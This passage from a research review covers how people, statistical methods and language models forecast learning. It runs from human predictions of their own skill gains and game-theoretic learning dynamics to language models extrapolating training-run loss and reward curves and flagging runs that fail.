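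That early accuracy was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. People overestimated how well they would start, and they expected to gain only 5.1 stars between the first and last rounds, when they actually gained 11.4. Practice corrected their estimate of the starting level but lowered the expected gain to 3.3. Without the first error to offset it, the underestimated gain made the whole forecast too low. The forecasters of Lollitoss made both errors about a stranger, expecting too good a start and only about half of the actual improvement.

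Learners do not always expect to stay near their last score. In another experiment, people learned a quick way to fold T-shirts. The first pair of shirts took them 145 seconds on average and the second pair 43. After the first pair, they predicted 54 seconds for the second, which was too pessimistic but far more accurate than predicting 145 seconds again. They had probably noticed that they spent much of the first attempt working out the fold.

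Warning people about the bias hardly helped. Billeter and colleagues told 25 students that people are too optimistic before they try mirror tracing and too pessimistic afterward. Before practice, the warning lowered the students' average forecast for round 1 from 12.6 stars to 11.5, but they completed only 8.3. After practice, a reminder raised their forecast for round 4 from 9.4 to 9.5, but they completed 24.2. Several said they had already allowed for the effect.

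Having made an embarrassingly high forecast doesn't explain the pessimism, either. Half of the students learning to type on a Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently from a standard one, made their first prediction only after a round of typing. They predicted 17.9 words for the next round and typed 20.0. Students who had also made a prediction at the start underestimated their performance by almost exactly as much.

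### Improvement that learners notice but don't project

After a first try, a learner knows how well they did but can't yet see a trend. Kornell and Hausman (2017), in *Performance bias*, therefore made the trend obvious before asking for a forecast.

In one experiment, 104 people each did 50 trials in which they looked at a cluster of stars for two seconds and guessed how many there were. Those who got honest feedback were right 44% of the time in the first half and 46% in the second. For the others, the researchers falsified a few results so that their accuracy appeared to rise from 22% to 57%. These people said they had improved but predicted no further gain over the next 25 trials. Since the improvement was fake, that prediction wasn't wrong about their real ability, and they may have attributed the better results to luck.

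Kornell and Hausman's second experiment avoids both problems. They showed 87 people letters one at a time, asked for each letter's position in the alphabet (11 for K), and gave the correct answer after each attempt. After 60 trials, people estimated their scores for the first 30 and the last 30, and the improvement they reported was close to their actual improvement. But their average prediction for the next 30 trials was no higher than their estimate for the last 30. They then improved by significantly more than they had predicted.

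When Kornell and Hausman worded the question differently, similar learners with similar records predicted too much improvement instead of too little. They asked 50 new people how they would do on the next 30 trials "in comparison" with the previous 30, and let them choose answers such as "1 better" or "2 worse". On average, participants predicted three more correct answers, which was more than they gained. Kornell and Hausman conclude that people believe improvement tends to continue, but don't apply this belief unless the question brings it to mind. They concede that the new wording may have pushed people to predict a gain.

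An earlier study found the same pattern. Kornell and Hausman recount that Kornell and Bjork took people through a list of word pairs four times and asked them each time to predict their score on the fourth test. People kept predicting roughly their most recent score, which is close to a last-value forecast.

All these forecasts predict how well someone will do without predicting which policy they will use. A person can know that K is 11 from memory or by counting on from a letter they already know. Learners who settle on these different policies could be equally accurate, much like the mice that used one side of the screen and the mice that used both.

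### The learner's forecast and an outsider's

Billeter and colleagues think learners are pessimistic because a new skill at first takes slow, deliberate effort, and people can't imagine how automatic it will soon become. After a first try at mirror tracing, 47 people predicted how much thought and concentration the task would take in round 4. They expected it to become easier, but by less than it did. The more people underestimated this change, the more they tended to underestimate their later performance, with a correlation of about 0.4. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a generally pessimistic person might make both errors.

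If the feeling of effort causes the error, someone who forecasts the learner's results from outside should not make it. *Underestimating Learning by Doing*, by Horn and Loewenstein, compares learners' predictions with those of outsiders. In the first study, 365 people did ten rounds of mirror tracing and repeatedly predicted their own results. In a later study, 433 other people each predicted the results of one of these learners.

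Before the first round, learners and outsiders were wrong in the same direction. Learners expected to trace 5.3 images and outsiders expected 5.1, while the learners actually managed about 2.5. After one round, the outsiders' average forecast for the next was 3.7, so they must have had some information about how the first had gone. From then on the two groups diverged. The table gives the skill of their average forecasts four rounds ahead, calculated from the averages that Horn and Loewenstein published:

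| Forecast made after | Forecast for | Learners predicting themselves | Outsiders predicting learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 5 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Round 2 | Round 6 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Round 3 | Round 7 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Round 4 | Round 8 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| Round 5 | Round 9 | −0.31 | 0.97 |
| Round 6 | Round 10 | −0.45 | 0.60 |

These scores make everyone's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. They also don't show whether an outsider could tell a fast learner from a slow one. The scores in the lower rows are imprecise too, because the learners were improving little by then and the last-value forecast was already close.

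The difference between the columns is still large. After round 6, learners who had just traced 4.7 images predicted only 4.4 for the next round and 4.5 for round 10. They were more pessimistic than a last-value forecast and than Kornell and Hausman's learners, who expected to stay level. The outsiders expected continued but shrinking gains. After round 1 they predicted an improvement of 0.9 images between rounds 2 and 5, and after round 6 they predicted an improvement of 0.5 between rounds 7 and 10. The actual improvements were 1.2 and 0.4. Like the Lollitoss forecasters, they knew that gains level off, and one round of evidence corrected most of their error about the level.

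The same early evidence barely improved the learners' longer-range forecasts. Before starting, they overestimated round 4 by 1.1 images, and after one round they underestimated round 5 by 1.0. The outsiders' error shrank from 1.2 images to 0.2. The effort learners felt could plausibly explain the difference, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, including what they knew about the earlier rounds. Like the outsiders, a program that extrapolates training curves would have only the scores to work from.

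Learners don't reliably become less pessimistic with experience. Their pessimism had disappeared by the fourth round in Billeter and colleagues' first experiment, but Horn and Loewenstein's mirror tracers still underestimated their next score by about 0.4 images after nine rounds of practice. In another of Horn and Loewenstein's studies, 378 people learned to translate Latin, a task that requires no motor skill. After one round, their forecast for the next was almost exactly right on average. After six rounds it was 0.7 too low, because their scores kept rising faster than their expectations.

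## Recovering a learner's rule or goal from a few observations

The people who forecast others' mirror tracing extended a learning curve without knowing the rule behind it. A forecaster who knew the rule could simulate the whole later path. In *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023) tried to recover the rules that simulated players followed from five observations at the start of a single run.

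### Constraints in place of data

The simulated players have policies that change smoothly, and the forecaster sees the probabilities themselves, not individual choices. The rule to recover is an equation for how fast each probability changes. A standard example is the *replicator* equation, in which an action becomes more likely if it pays more than the player's average:

rate of change of p(i) = p(i) · (payoff of i − average payoff)

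In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If x and y are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, the equation for player 1 becomes

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

When player 1 plays heads with probability x = 0.25 and player 2 with probability y = 0.125, player 1 moves toward tails at 0.28 per unit of time. Player 2, who wants the choices to differ, moves toward heads, and both probabilities cycle endlessly around 50%.

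A forecaster who uses Sakos and colleagues' method, SIAR, knows the payoffs but not this equation. The forecaster assumes that the rate of change is a polynomial in the probabilities, here of degree three, and looks for coefficients that match the observed rates. Five observations are too few, because a cubic in x and y has 10 coefficients and each observation supplies one equation. Infinitely many cubics therefore fit perfectly.

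SIAR makes up for the missing data with constraints. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, players never move toward a lower payoff, and interchangeable players all follow the same rule. Each constraint has to hold at every possible combination of probabilities, which a computer can't check one by one. SIAR therefore searches for a way to build the relevant polynomial from sums of squares, which can't be negative anywhere.

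In matching pennies, the constraints on probabilities and payoffs do almost all the work. Heads pays player 1 more when y is above one half and less when y is below it, so dx/dt has to switch sign there, and the cubic must contain the factor (2y − 1). Whatever multiplies this factor can't be negative. It also has to be zero at x = 0 and x = 1, since otherwise some values of y would push x out of its range. The only cubics left are

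dx/dt = c · x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

The observations only have to settle c, the player's speed of adjustment, and a single exact observation would be enough.

### Tests on simulated players

Sakos and colleagues observed a game of matching pennies at five moments between times 0 and 0.8 and forecast its path from time 1 to time 10. One loop takes about 8 units of time under the replicator equation, so the observations covered a tenth of a loop and the forecast slightly more than a whole one. SIAR's forecast almost coincided with the true path. The baseline, SINDy, is a standard method that looks for an equation with few terms and uses no knowledge of the game. Its forecast was accurate only close to the observations. When the researchers added noise to the data, SIAR still came close to the true rule, but only with both constraints.

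This is a free-running forecast of a single run from its own beginning, which few of the studies of human players attempted. But it relies on information that human players don't provide. To estimate a probability of 25% with a standard error of one percentage point, an observer would have to see about 1,900 choices, and the player would have to stop learning while making them.

Another test used games with up to ten players. Each player chooses one of two routes and loses 1 for every player on that route. In equilibrium, half the players take each route, which ten players can do in 252 ways. In each of 35 conditions, Sakos and colleagues recovered 100 rules, each from five observations, and used each rule to forecast where play would settle from 1,000 new starting points. A forecast was correct if it was within 0.01 of the true endpoint. Average accuracy rounded to 100% in 33 of the 35 conditions,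 and the lowest was 96.1%.

The task has 252 possible endpoints, but a forecaster could predict the right one by ranking the players by their starting probability of taking the first route, without estimating any rule. All players follow the same rule, so two players with equal probabilities will stay equal, and a player who starts out more likely than another to take the first route will remain so. If half the players end up on each route, those on the first route will be the half that was most likely to take it at the start. The ranking isn't quite enough for Q-learning players, a smooth version of the softmax reinforcement learner, because they never stop exploring and their final probabilities depend on how much they explore. Both scores below 100% came from these players.

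### Chaos

The hardest test was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and each tie transfers 0.25 from player 2 to player 1. If ties are worth nothing, replicator players move in regular loops. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in 2002 that with any other value for ties, some paths are *chaotic*, which means that two paths that start almost together separate exponentially:

gap at time t ≈ starting gap · e^(t/L)

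The *Lyapunov time*, L, is the time in which a small gap between two paths grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). SIAR's forecasts stayed within 0.01 of the true paths for at least 8 Lyapunov times. A gap grows about 3,000-fold in that time, so the recovered rule must have been nearly exact.

Even the exact rule gives poor long-range forecasts if the forecaster is slightly wrong about the starting point. The table shows how soon such a forecast would be off by 0.1.

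| Error in the starting probabilities | Time until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 Lyapunov times |
| 0.001 | 4.6 Lyapunov times |
| 0.000001 | 11.5 Lyapunov times |

Measuring the starting state 10,000 times more precisely makes the useful forecast only five times longer. Unlike in the urn example, the starting state fully determines what follows. The forecast eventually fails because nobody can measure that state precisely enough.

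Some features of chaotic play are easier to forecast than its exact path. Sakos and colleagues marked where long paths crossed a particular slice of the space of strategies. The crossings under the recovered rule were almost indistinguishable from the true ones, so the rule captured which mixtures the players keep returning to.

### The average of play that never settles

When play keeps cycling, a forecaster may also be able to predict its average. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) tested such a forecast with groups of eight people. The table shows what a player earned in two of the paper's games, first the unstable one and then the stable one.

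| Player's choice | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 / 36 | 0 / 24 | 66 / 66 |
| Paper | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors | 0 / 24 | 72 / 96 | 60 / 36 |

Both games have the same equilibrium of 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, and in every column their payoffs rank the three choices in the same order. Yet if a group moves steadily toward its best reply, play spirals in to the equilibrium in the stable game and loops around it permanently in the unstable one. *What preferences can – and cannot – predict in multi-agent online learning* (2026) shows something similar for a wide class of learning rules. A forecaster who knows only which outcomes players prefer may be unable to tell which long-run outcomes are stable, because that can depend on the size of the payoffs.

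The loop is known as a Shapley polygon, after the economist who found the first such case in 1964, and the forecast is its time average, or *TASP*. In the unstable game the loop has three legs. On the first, Paper is the best reply, and the shares of the other two actions shrink by a factor of e per unit of time. Rock's share falls from 69.4% to 15.6%, which takes ln(69.4/15.6) = 1.49 units. Scissors is then the best reply for 2.17 units and Rock for 1.17. Since every share returns to its starting value after a full loop, an action's average share equals the fraction of time for which it is the best reply. That gives 24% Rock, 31% Paper and 45% Scissors, with no parameters to estimate. (If players give all past moves equal weight, even the average never settles, because each loop takes longer than the one before.)

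Each person played against the average of the group for three minutes at a time, while watching a colored map that showed what every mixture would currently earn. When mixtures could change only gradually, the groups typically circled the equilibrium about ten times. They moved in the predicted direction, and in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed the game. The cycles were larger in the unstable game, as predicted, but they also persisted in the stable game, where they should have died out. When people chose in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent.

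Equilibrium predicted average play better than an equal split did, and the TASP was more accurate still where it differed from equilibrium. Its gain over equilibrium was modest, because the two forecasts were never more than 6 percentage points apart. Neither forecast shows what a group is doing at a given moment, since Rock's share ranges from 2% to 69% on the theoretical loop.

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) had earlier used games in which the two forecasts were far apart. They added a fourth action, Dumb, which is never the best reply to any single action but makes up half of equilibrium play. In the unstable version, Dumb has no share of the TASP. They had 144 people play 80 rounds against random opponents, at either a low rate of pay or one 2.5 times higher.

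| Game and pay | Equilibrium forecast for Dumb | TASP forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| Unstable, low | 50% | 0% | 37% |
| Stable, high | 50% | – | 38% |
| Stable, low | 50% | – | 42% |

The theory correctly predicted that people would choose Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay. But they chose it at a rate about halfway between the forecasts, which was close to the 25% expected from random choice. People responded to payoffs too weakly for the theory to apply. In a softmax version of the model, the loop appears only if λ is above about 0.17, and the average estimates for these players were all below 0.07.

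### Forecasts under new payoffs

A forecaster may have watched learners under one set of payoffs and need to know what they would do under another. For example, a video platform may want to know how its creators will react to a new system of rewards. *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a population as shifting between options in whatever way maximizes the gain from moving minus the cost of moving. The new payoffs determine the gain. A neural network estimates the cost from earlier data, on the assumption that this cost doesn't depend on the payoffs.

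With two options, suppose that the first pays d more than the second and that the population moves toward it at speed v. The model maximizes

d·v − ½·g·v²

which gives v = d/g. If the cost g is 4, a payoff advantage of 2 produces a speed of 0.5, and an advantage of 4 produces a speed of 1. The replicator equation is the special case in which g = 1/(x(1 − x)), where x is the first option's share.

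Wang and colleagues trained their model on simulated populations and tested it on payoffs absent from the training data. The table gives root-mean-square errors of free-running forecasts for replicator populations with three options. Every method received the payoffs. A neural ODE is a neural network that learns the direction of movement without a built-in theory. CoDA is designed for changing conditions.

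| Method | Rock-paper-scissors, rules reversed | Congestion, new costs |
|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 0.404 | 0.048 |
| SIAR | 0.305 | 0.088 |
| Neural ODE | 0.149 | 0.021 |
| CoDA, better version | 0.141 | 0.021 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The largest gain came on reversed rock-paper-scissors, a test that suits the model very well. The reversal negates every payoff, so the correct forecast is the old motion in the opposite direction. A model in which speed is proportional to payoff predicts this automatically, while the other methods had data from only one direction. The model also had the lowest errors for learners that update in separate steps, which don't exactly fit its assumptions.

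The new payoffs have to resemble some combination of the old ones. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a one-step forecast, and the bound gets worse as this resemblance weakens. If the training payoffs never gave anyone a reason to move between two of the options, the data contain no information about the cost of that move.

A more serious limitation for human learners is that the model can settle only at an equilibrium as long as every option stays in use. In the randomly drawn games that Erev and colleagues studied, people were often still far from equilibrium after 500 rounds, and in one game they moved away from it.

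Wang and colleagues also forecast the mix of 15 content categories among trending YouTube videos in countries left out of training. Their model had the lowest error whether they trained it on three countries or nine. But they had to construct the payoffs from viewers' engagement, and their baselines did not include the last-value forecast, which could be hard to beat if the mix changes slowly.

### Inferring what a learner wants

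All these methods take the payoffs as known and estimate the rule. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reverse the problem. An observer sees only the learner's choices and has to work out how much the learner values each action. The observer assumes very little about the rule, only that the learner's *regret* grows slowly. Over T rounds,

regret = T · (value of the best action) − (total value of the actions taken)

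A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero. It can make any mistakes early on, as long as they become negligible when averaged over all rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use f(T) to denote an upper limit on the regret.

An observer can find such a learner's best action by always guessing the learner's last choice. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0.6 and C is worth 0. The loss in each round is the difference in value from A.

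| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's choice | C | B | B | A | A | A | |
| Learner's loss | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Observer's guess | C | C | B | B | A | A | |
| Observer's loss | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

The observer repeats each of the learner's mistakes one round later. It must also make its first guess blindly, which adds at most 1 to its loss. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T).

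Copying the last choice is the same as the last-value forecast, so for this purpose the simplest baseline is nearly as good as the learner. This isn't much help early on. If f(T) is the square root of T, the observer can lose up to 4.2 out of a possible 10 after 10 rounds, and up to 101, or about 1% of the maximum, after 10,000 rounds.

The observer can't in general learn how much the learner values the other actions. If a learner chooses A in every round, A might be worth 1 and the other two actions nothing, or all three might be worth a third. The learner has zero regret in both cases, and the record is identical. However long the observer watches, any estimate of A's value must be off by at least a third in one of the two cases. If A becomes unavailable, the observer can't predict what the learner will choose.

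A *Boltzmann* learner reveals more because it keeps making mistakes. It chooses by the softmax rule, and its estimates of the actions' values gradually become correct. With the values 1, 0.6 and 0 and λ = 2, it eventually chooses A 63% of the time, B 28% and C 9%. The observer can work backward from these frequencies:

value of A − value of B = ln(63/28) / 2 ≈ 0.4

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the average error of this method shrinks toward zero. The learner's early choices distort the frequencies, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. The observer has to know λ, because doubling λ and halving all the differences in value would produce the same choices. The observer can recover only differences in value from the frequencies, and so needs a convention to set the overall level.

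A learner's rule or goal is much harder to recover when λ is high. At λ = 20, this learner would choose C about twice in a billion rounds, so the observer would probably never see it. At λ = 2, C is common enough to measure, but the learner loses about 0.2 per round forever, so it is not a no-regret learner.

### A neural network that predicts new agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to learn such inferences from data, without assuming a particular rule or goal. Its network, ToMnet, learned from the behavior of many artificial agents moving around small grids with walls and four kinds of object. Given a few past episodes of a new agent, it predicted that agent's next move and which object it would take.

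In one experiment, the researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents that were themselves neural networks and tested it on another 120. The agents differed in which object they preferred, whether they could see and whether they had a memory. ToMnet inferred these differences from the agents' behavior. It also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

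None of these agents was still learning. Some followed fixed probabilities, some planned perfectly from the start, and the neural networks had finished their training. Each agent's goal stayed the same and no agent carried memories between episodes, so the order of an agent's past episodes didn't matter. ToMnet processes each past episode separately and adds up the results, which discards the order. It would therefore represent an improving agent the same way as one that went through the same episodes in reverse.

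## Language models forecasting training runs from their first fifth

An AI model in training is still learning, unlike the agents that ToMnet observed, and its developers log its progress as a curve that a forecaster can try to extend. Zhao and colleagues gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. Each run trained a language model, so the learners and the main forecasters were the same kind of system.

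Language models go through up to three kinds of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In *fine-tuning*, it trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

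The curve for pretraining and fine-tuning shows the *loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5 corresponds to a geometric average probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and a loss of 3 to 5%. Reinforcement learning runs usually log the *reward*, the average score of the model's answers, such as the share of math problems it solves.

### One run from prefix to endpoint

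Researchers extrapolated learning curves long before language models could, mostly to save computing time. *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020) notes that human experts commonly stop runs that look unlikely to beat the best one so far. *HAMLET* (2020) describes programs that do this automatically, for example by fitting a probabilistic model to the first part of a curve. Most such programs use only numbers, but Zhao and colleagues also gave their forecasters a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code.

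For a loss curve, the prefix consists of ten averages, each covering 2% of the run's planned length. The forecaster predicts the loss at 30%, 40% and so on up to 100%. In the paper's main example, the learner was a tiny one-layer model whose loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 during the prefix. The table compares part of the forecast by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the actual losses.

| Share of the run | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
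|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 5.70 | 5.50 | 5.42 | 5.28 | 5.22 | 5.14 |
| Claude's forecast | 5.70 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 5.26 | 5.12 | 4.98 |
| Last-value forecast | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.79 |

Claude's average error over all eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for the last-value forecast, so its skill was 0.96. When Claude saw only the curve, without the run's settings and text, its skill was 0.53. The settings and text rarely helped that much on loss curves.

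### Skill on loss curves

The strongest baseline was LC-PFN, a neural network trained on synthetic learning curves (Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues, *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, 2023). Its only input is the prefix. NCPL is a predictor that Zhao and colleagues trained on past runs. The table gives skill scores for LC-PFN, NCPL and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

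| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

General-purpose models for forecasting time series did poorly. Over pretraining and fine-tuning together, Chronos-2 had a skill of 0.17 and TimesFM-2.5 had −0.46.

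Claude's lead over LC-PFN in pretraining is too small to be significant, but the two were good at different runs. Claude's error was 71% larger than LC-PFN's on the quarter of loss curves that LC-PFN predicted best, and 36% to 47% smaller on the other three quarters.

Pretraining loss is fairly predictable because it falls smoothly and depends heavily on settings that developers choose in advance. One of these is the *learning rate*, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts the loss from the sum of all learning rates so far and from how the rate has declined. After being fitted to a few learning rate schedules, the formula accurately predicted loss curves for others.

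Language models had their largest advantage when they were given very little of a run. The next table gives errors on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, as multiples of the error of a last-value forecast made 20% of the way through the run.

| Share of the run seen | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.80 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| LC-PFN | 2.13 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

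By the halfway point, the curve fitter was as accurate as Claude.

More information about the experiment sometimes made forecasts worse. On fine-tuning runs, giving Claude the settings, description and code lowered its skill by 0.19. Most of the loss in skill came from runs that passed through the same data several times. When the prompt gave the number of passes, Claude typically predicted that the training loss would fall 2.7 times as far from the cutoff as it did, and nearly all of its explanations mentioned memorization or overfitting. One such run had a loss of 0.625 at the cutoff and 0.526 at the end. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full information. GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted its forecasts in the same direction but by less, and became more accurate.

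The extra information helped most when the prefix was misleading. Many runs begin with a *warmup*, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero, so the early curve reflects unusually small steps. The full information cut Claude's error by about a third on pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half the prefix.

All the runs were public, so the language models' training data might have included some of the results. Zhao and colleagues checked this with 129 runs that began after they had fixed the models and prompts. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol both had a skill of 0.74 on these runs, compared with 0.64 for LC-PFN, so memorized results can't explain their accuracy on them. However, most of the new runs were pretraining runs with smooth curves, and a simple regression model trained on older runs did about as well, at 0.76.

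### Reward curves

In reinforcement learning runs, rewards fluctuate so much that the trend within a prefix may be no larger than the noise, which makes it hard to forecast better than by repeating the last value. Claude's lead over LC-PFN on these runs is still significant. Giving Claude the description, settings and code raised its skill from 0.33 to 0.43, which accounts for about a third of that lead. The same information made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's skill.

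Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but had a skill of −0.15 on reinforcement learning. It predicted too much improvement, unlike the people who practiced mirror tracing, who predicted too little. In 49% of its forecasts, the predicted path went outside the range of values the run reached, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This bias helped on 30 runs where rewards typically kept rising, and Gemini was the only language model whose forecasts for the end of those runs weren't significantly too low.

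Other researchers have predicted reward curves much more accurately under easier conditions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

reward = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing time spent so far, R₀ is the starting reward and A is the ceiling. M is the computing time at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% correct with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

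Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first half of a run, 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), and it closely predicted the reward up to 100,000. They had selected the training recipe partly for its stability, and they measured reward on 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems, which averages out much of the noise. Zhao and colleagues' forecasters mostly saw rewards logged during training, from more than 20 projects with different recipes. LC-PFN's forecasts of those runs improved when it saw half of each run instead of a fifth, but GPT-5.6 Sol's did not.

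Even a very good fit may not determine the endpoint. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a rule in which reward rises by the same amount each time computing time doubles. Both fit the observed part of the runs almost perfectly and gave reliable forecasts up to twice the computing time in math, though the forecasts were less reliable in coding and planning. But only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so the two forecasts must eventually diverge.

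### Sparse logs

The community runs came from 184 authors who shared their models on Hugging Face, a public platform. All the methods lost most of their skill on these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than the last-value forecast on the reinforcement learning runs among them.

Better descriptions of the runs would probably not have helped much. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the details that identified a run, or added everything they could recover about it, the errors changed by at most 4%. The logs are a likelier cause of the errors. A typical 2% window of a community run contained 7 measurements, compared with 59 in runs from large projects. Zhao and colleagues thinned the large projects' logs to the same density and added noise, then fitted the best smooth curve to each whole run. The curve's error rose almost to the level for community runs. This shows that even the best smooth curve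 fits such logs poorly, but it doesn't directly measure how much skill the language models lost because of them.

### Evidence from other runs

Forecasters of human play often had to rely on other people's games, and records of similar learners also help in forecasting training runs. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs and asked GPT-5.6 Sol 125 questions about pretraining and fine-tuning. Including the complete curves of the three past runs with the most similar settings in each prompt cut the model's error by 39%. Three randomly chosen runs made little difference, and a database of only 17 runs did not clearly help, so similarity matters. However, the added runs more than doubled the error on more than a tenth of the questions.

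A curve fitter used those curves about as well as a language model did. FT-PFN, which is related to LC-PFN, had a skill of 0.82 when it received the same three related runs and their settings, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the related runs, FT-PFN scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67.

The benefit can easily look larger than it is if the forecaster has access to runs closely related to the one being tested. Developers often train a *sweep*, a group of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate. NCPL's skill on loss curves was 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the tested run's sweep, but 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues removed them. For the 39% figure, they excluded the tested run's own sweep from the search. Erev and Roth's twelve games posed a similar problem, because some were variants of one another.

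### A change that the curve doesn't show yet

A description of a training run can reveal planned changes that don't yet show in its curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models for 500 steps each. In half of them, a code change froze the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from step 150 onward. The forecasters saw only the first 100 steps and had to say which of two otherwise identical runs would end with the lower loss.

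Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol both ordered all 36 such pairs correctly when they had a description of each run. Without the descriptions, they did no better than picking whichever run was ahead at the time of the forecast, which was right 46% of the time. But freezing the embeddings always made the result worse, so a forecaster who assumed that any change does harm would also have ordered all 36 pairs correctly.

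A second set of 72 runs ruled out that shortcut. In half of the 36 test pairs, the change froze the embeddings, and in the other half it unfroze previously frozen embeddings, which lowered the loss. With the descriptions, GPT-5.6 Sol again ordered all 36 pairs correctly and Claude 35. In 18 further pairs, the run that was behind at the cutoff always finished ahead. Both models ordered all 18 incorrectly from the curves alone and correctly with the descriptions. This is good evidence that they could predict the effect of this particular change. But the effects were large and involved only one mechanism, so the result may not extend to small or unfamiliar changes.

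The wording of the question also mattered. In the first set of runs, Zhao and colleagues compared the direct answers with the order implied by separate forecasts for each run. On pairs that differed in the code change or in how the learning rate declined, GPT-5.6 Sol's direct answers were right 72% of the time, and the order implied by its separate forecasts was right 54% of the time.

### Tools added little

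Giving the models more information helped much more than having them put in more effort. Zhao and colleagues let Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol work on 250 questions as agents that could open files and run Python code for up to twenty turns, which cost two to five times as much as a single answer. Claude's skill rose by 0.09 on fine-tuning runs but didn't change significantly on the others, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't improve. Letting the agents also search the literature and public code raised the cost further and made little difference. The agents behaved much like researchers, fitting curves and reading the code, but in a smaller pilot none of them revised a forecast after writing it down.

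### Failing runs

Some runs collapse, which can mean that the loss jumps and never recovers, the reward crashes, or the numbers overflow. Zhao and colleagues selected 100 failed runs, matched each with two healthy ones, and asked forecasters for the probability that each run would fail. They scored these forecasts by *AUROC*, the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen failing run a higher probability of failure than a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

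With a lead time of 2% of the run's planned length, Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.73. At 10%, Claude scored 0.61 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67. LC-PFN was never better than guessing.

Zhao and colleagues set the monitors to allow one false alarm for every five healthy runs, a rate at which random alarms would catch about 20% of failures. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%. A set of decision trees using statistics of the curve caught 41%, more than any other monitor except a simple threshold, which caught 51% but used the same measurement that had defined 38 of the failures. Stopping runs whenever the trees raised an alarm would have saved 20% of the planned training per failed run and lost 17% per healthy run. Because there were twice as many healthy runs, it would have lost more training than it saved.

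Warnings can be much better in a simpler setting. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.95 for several statistics of the loss, but the networks were small and practiced one kind of arithmetic, and the test covered only one known kind of sudden jump in the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that in a 375-billion-parameter model, the size of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, gave little warning of jumps in the loss. It rose only so close to a jump that the rise may have been part of it.

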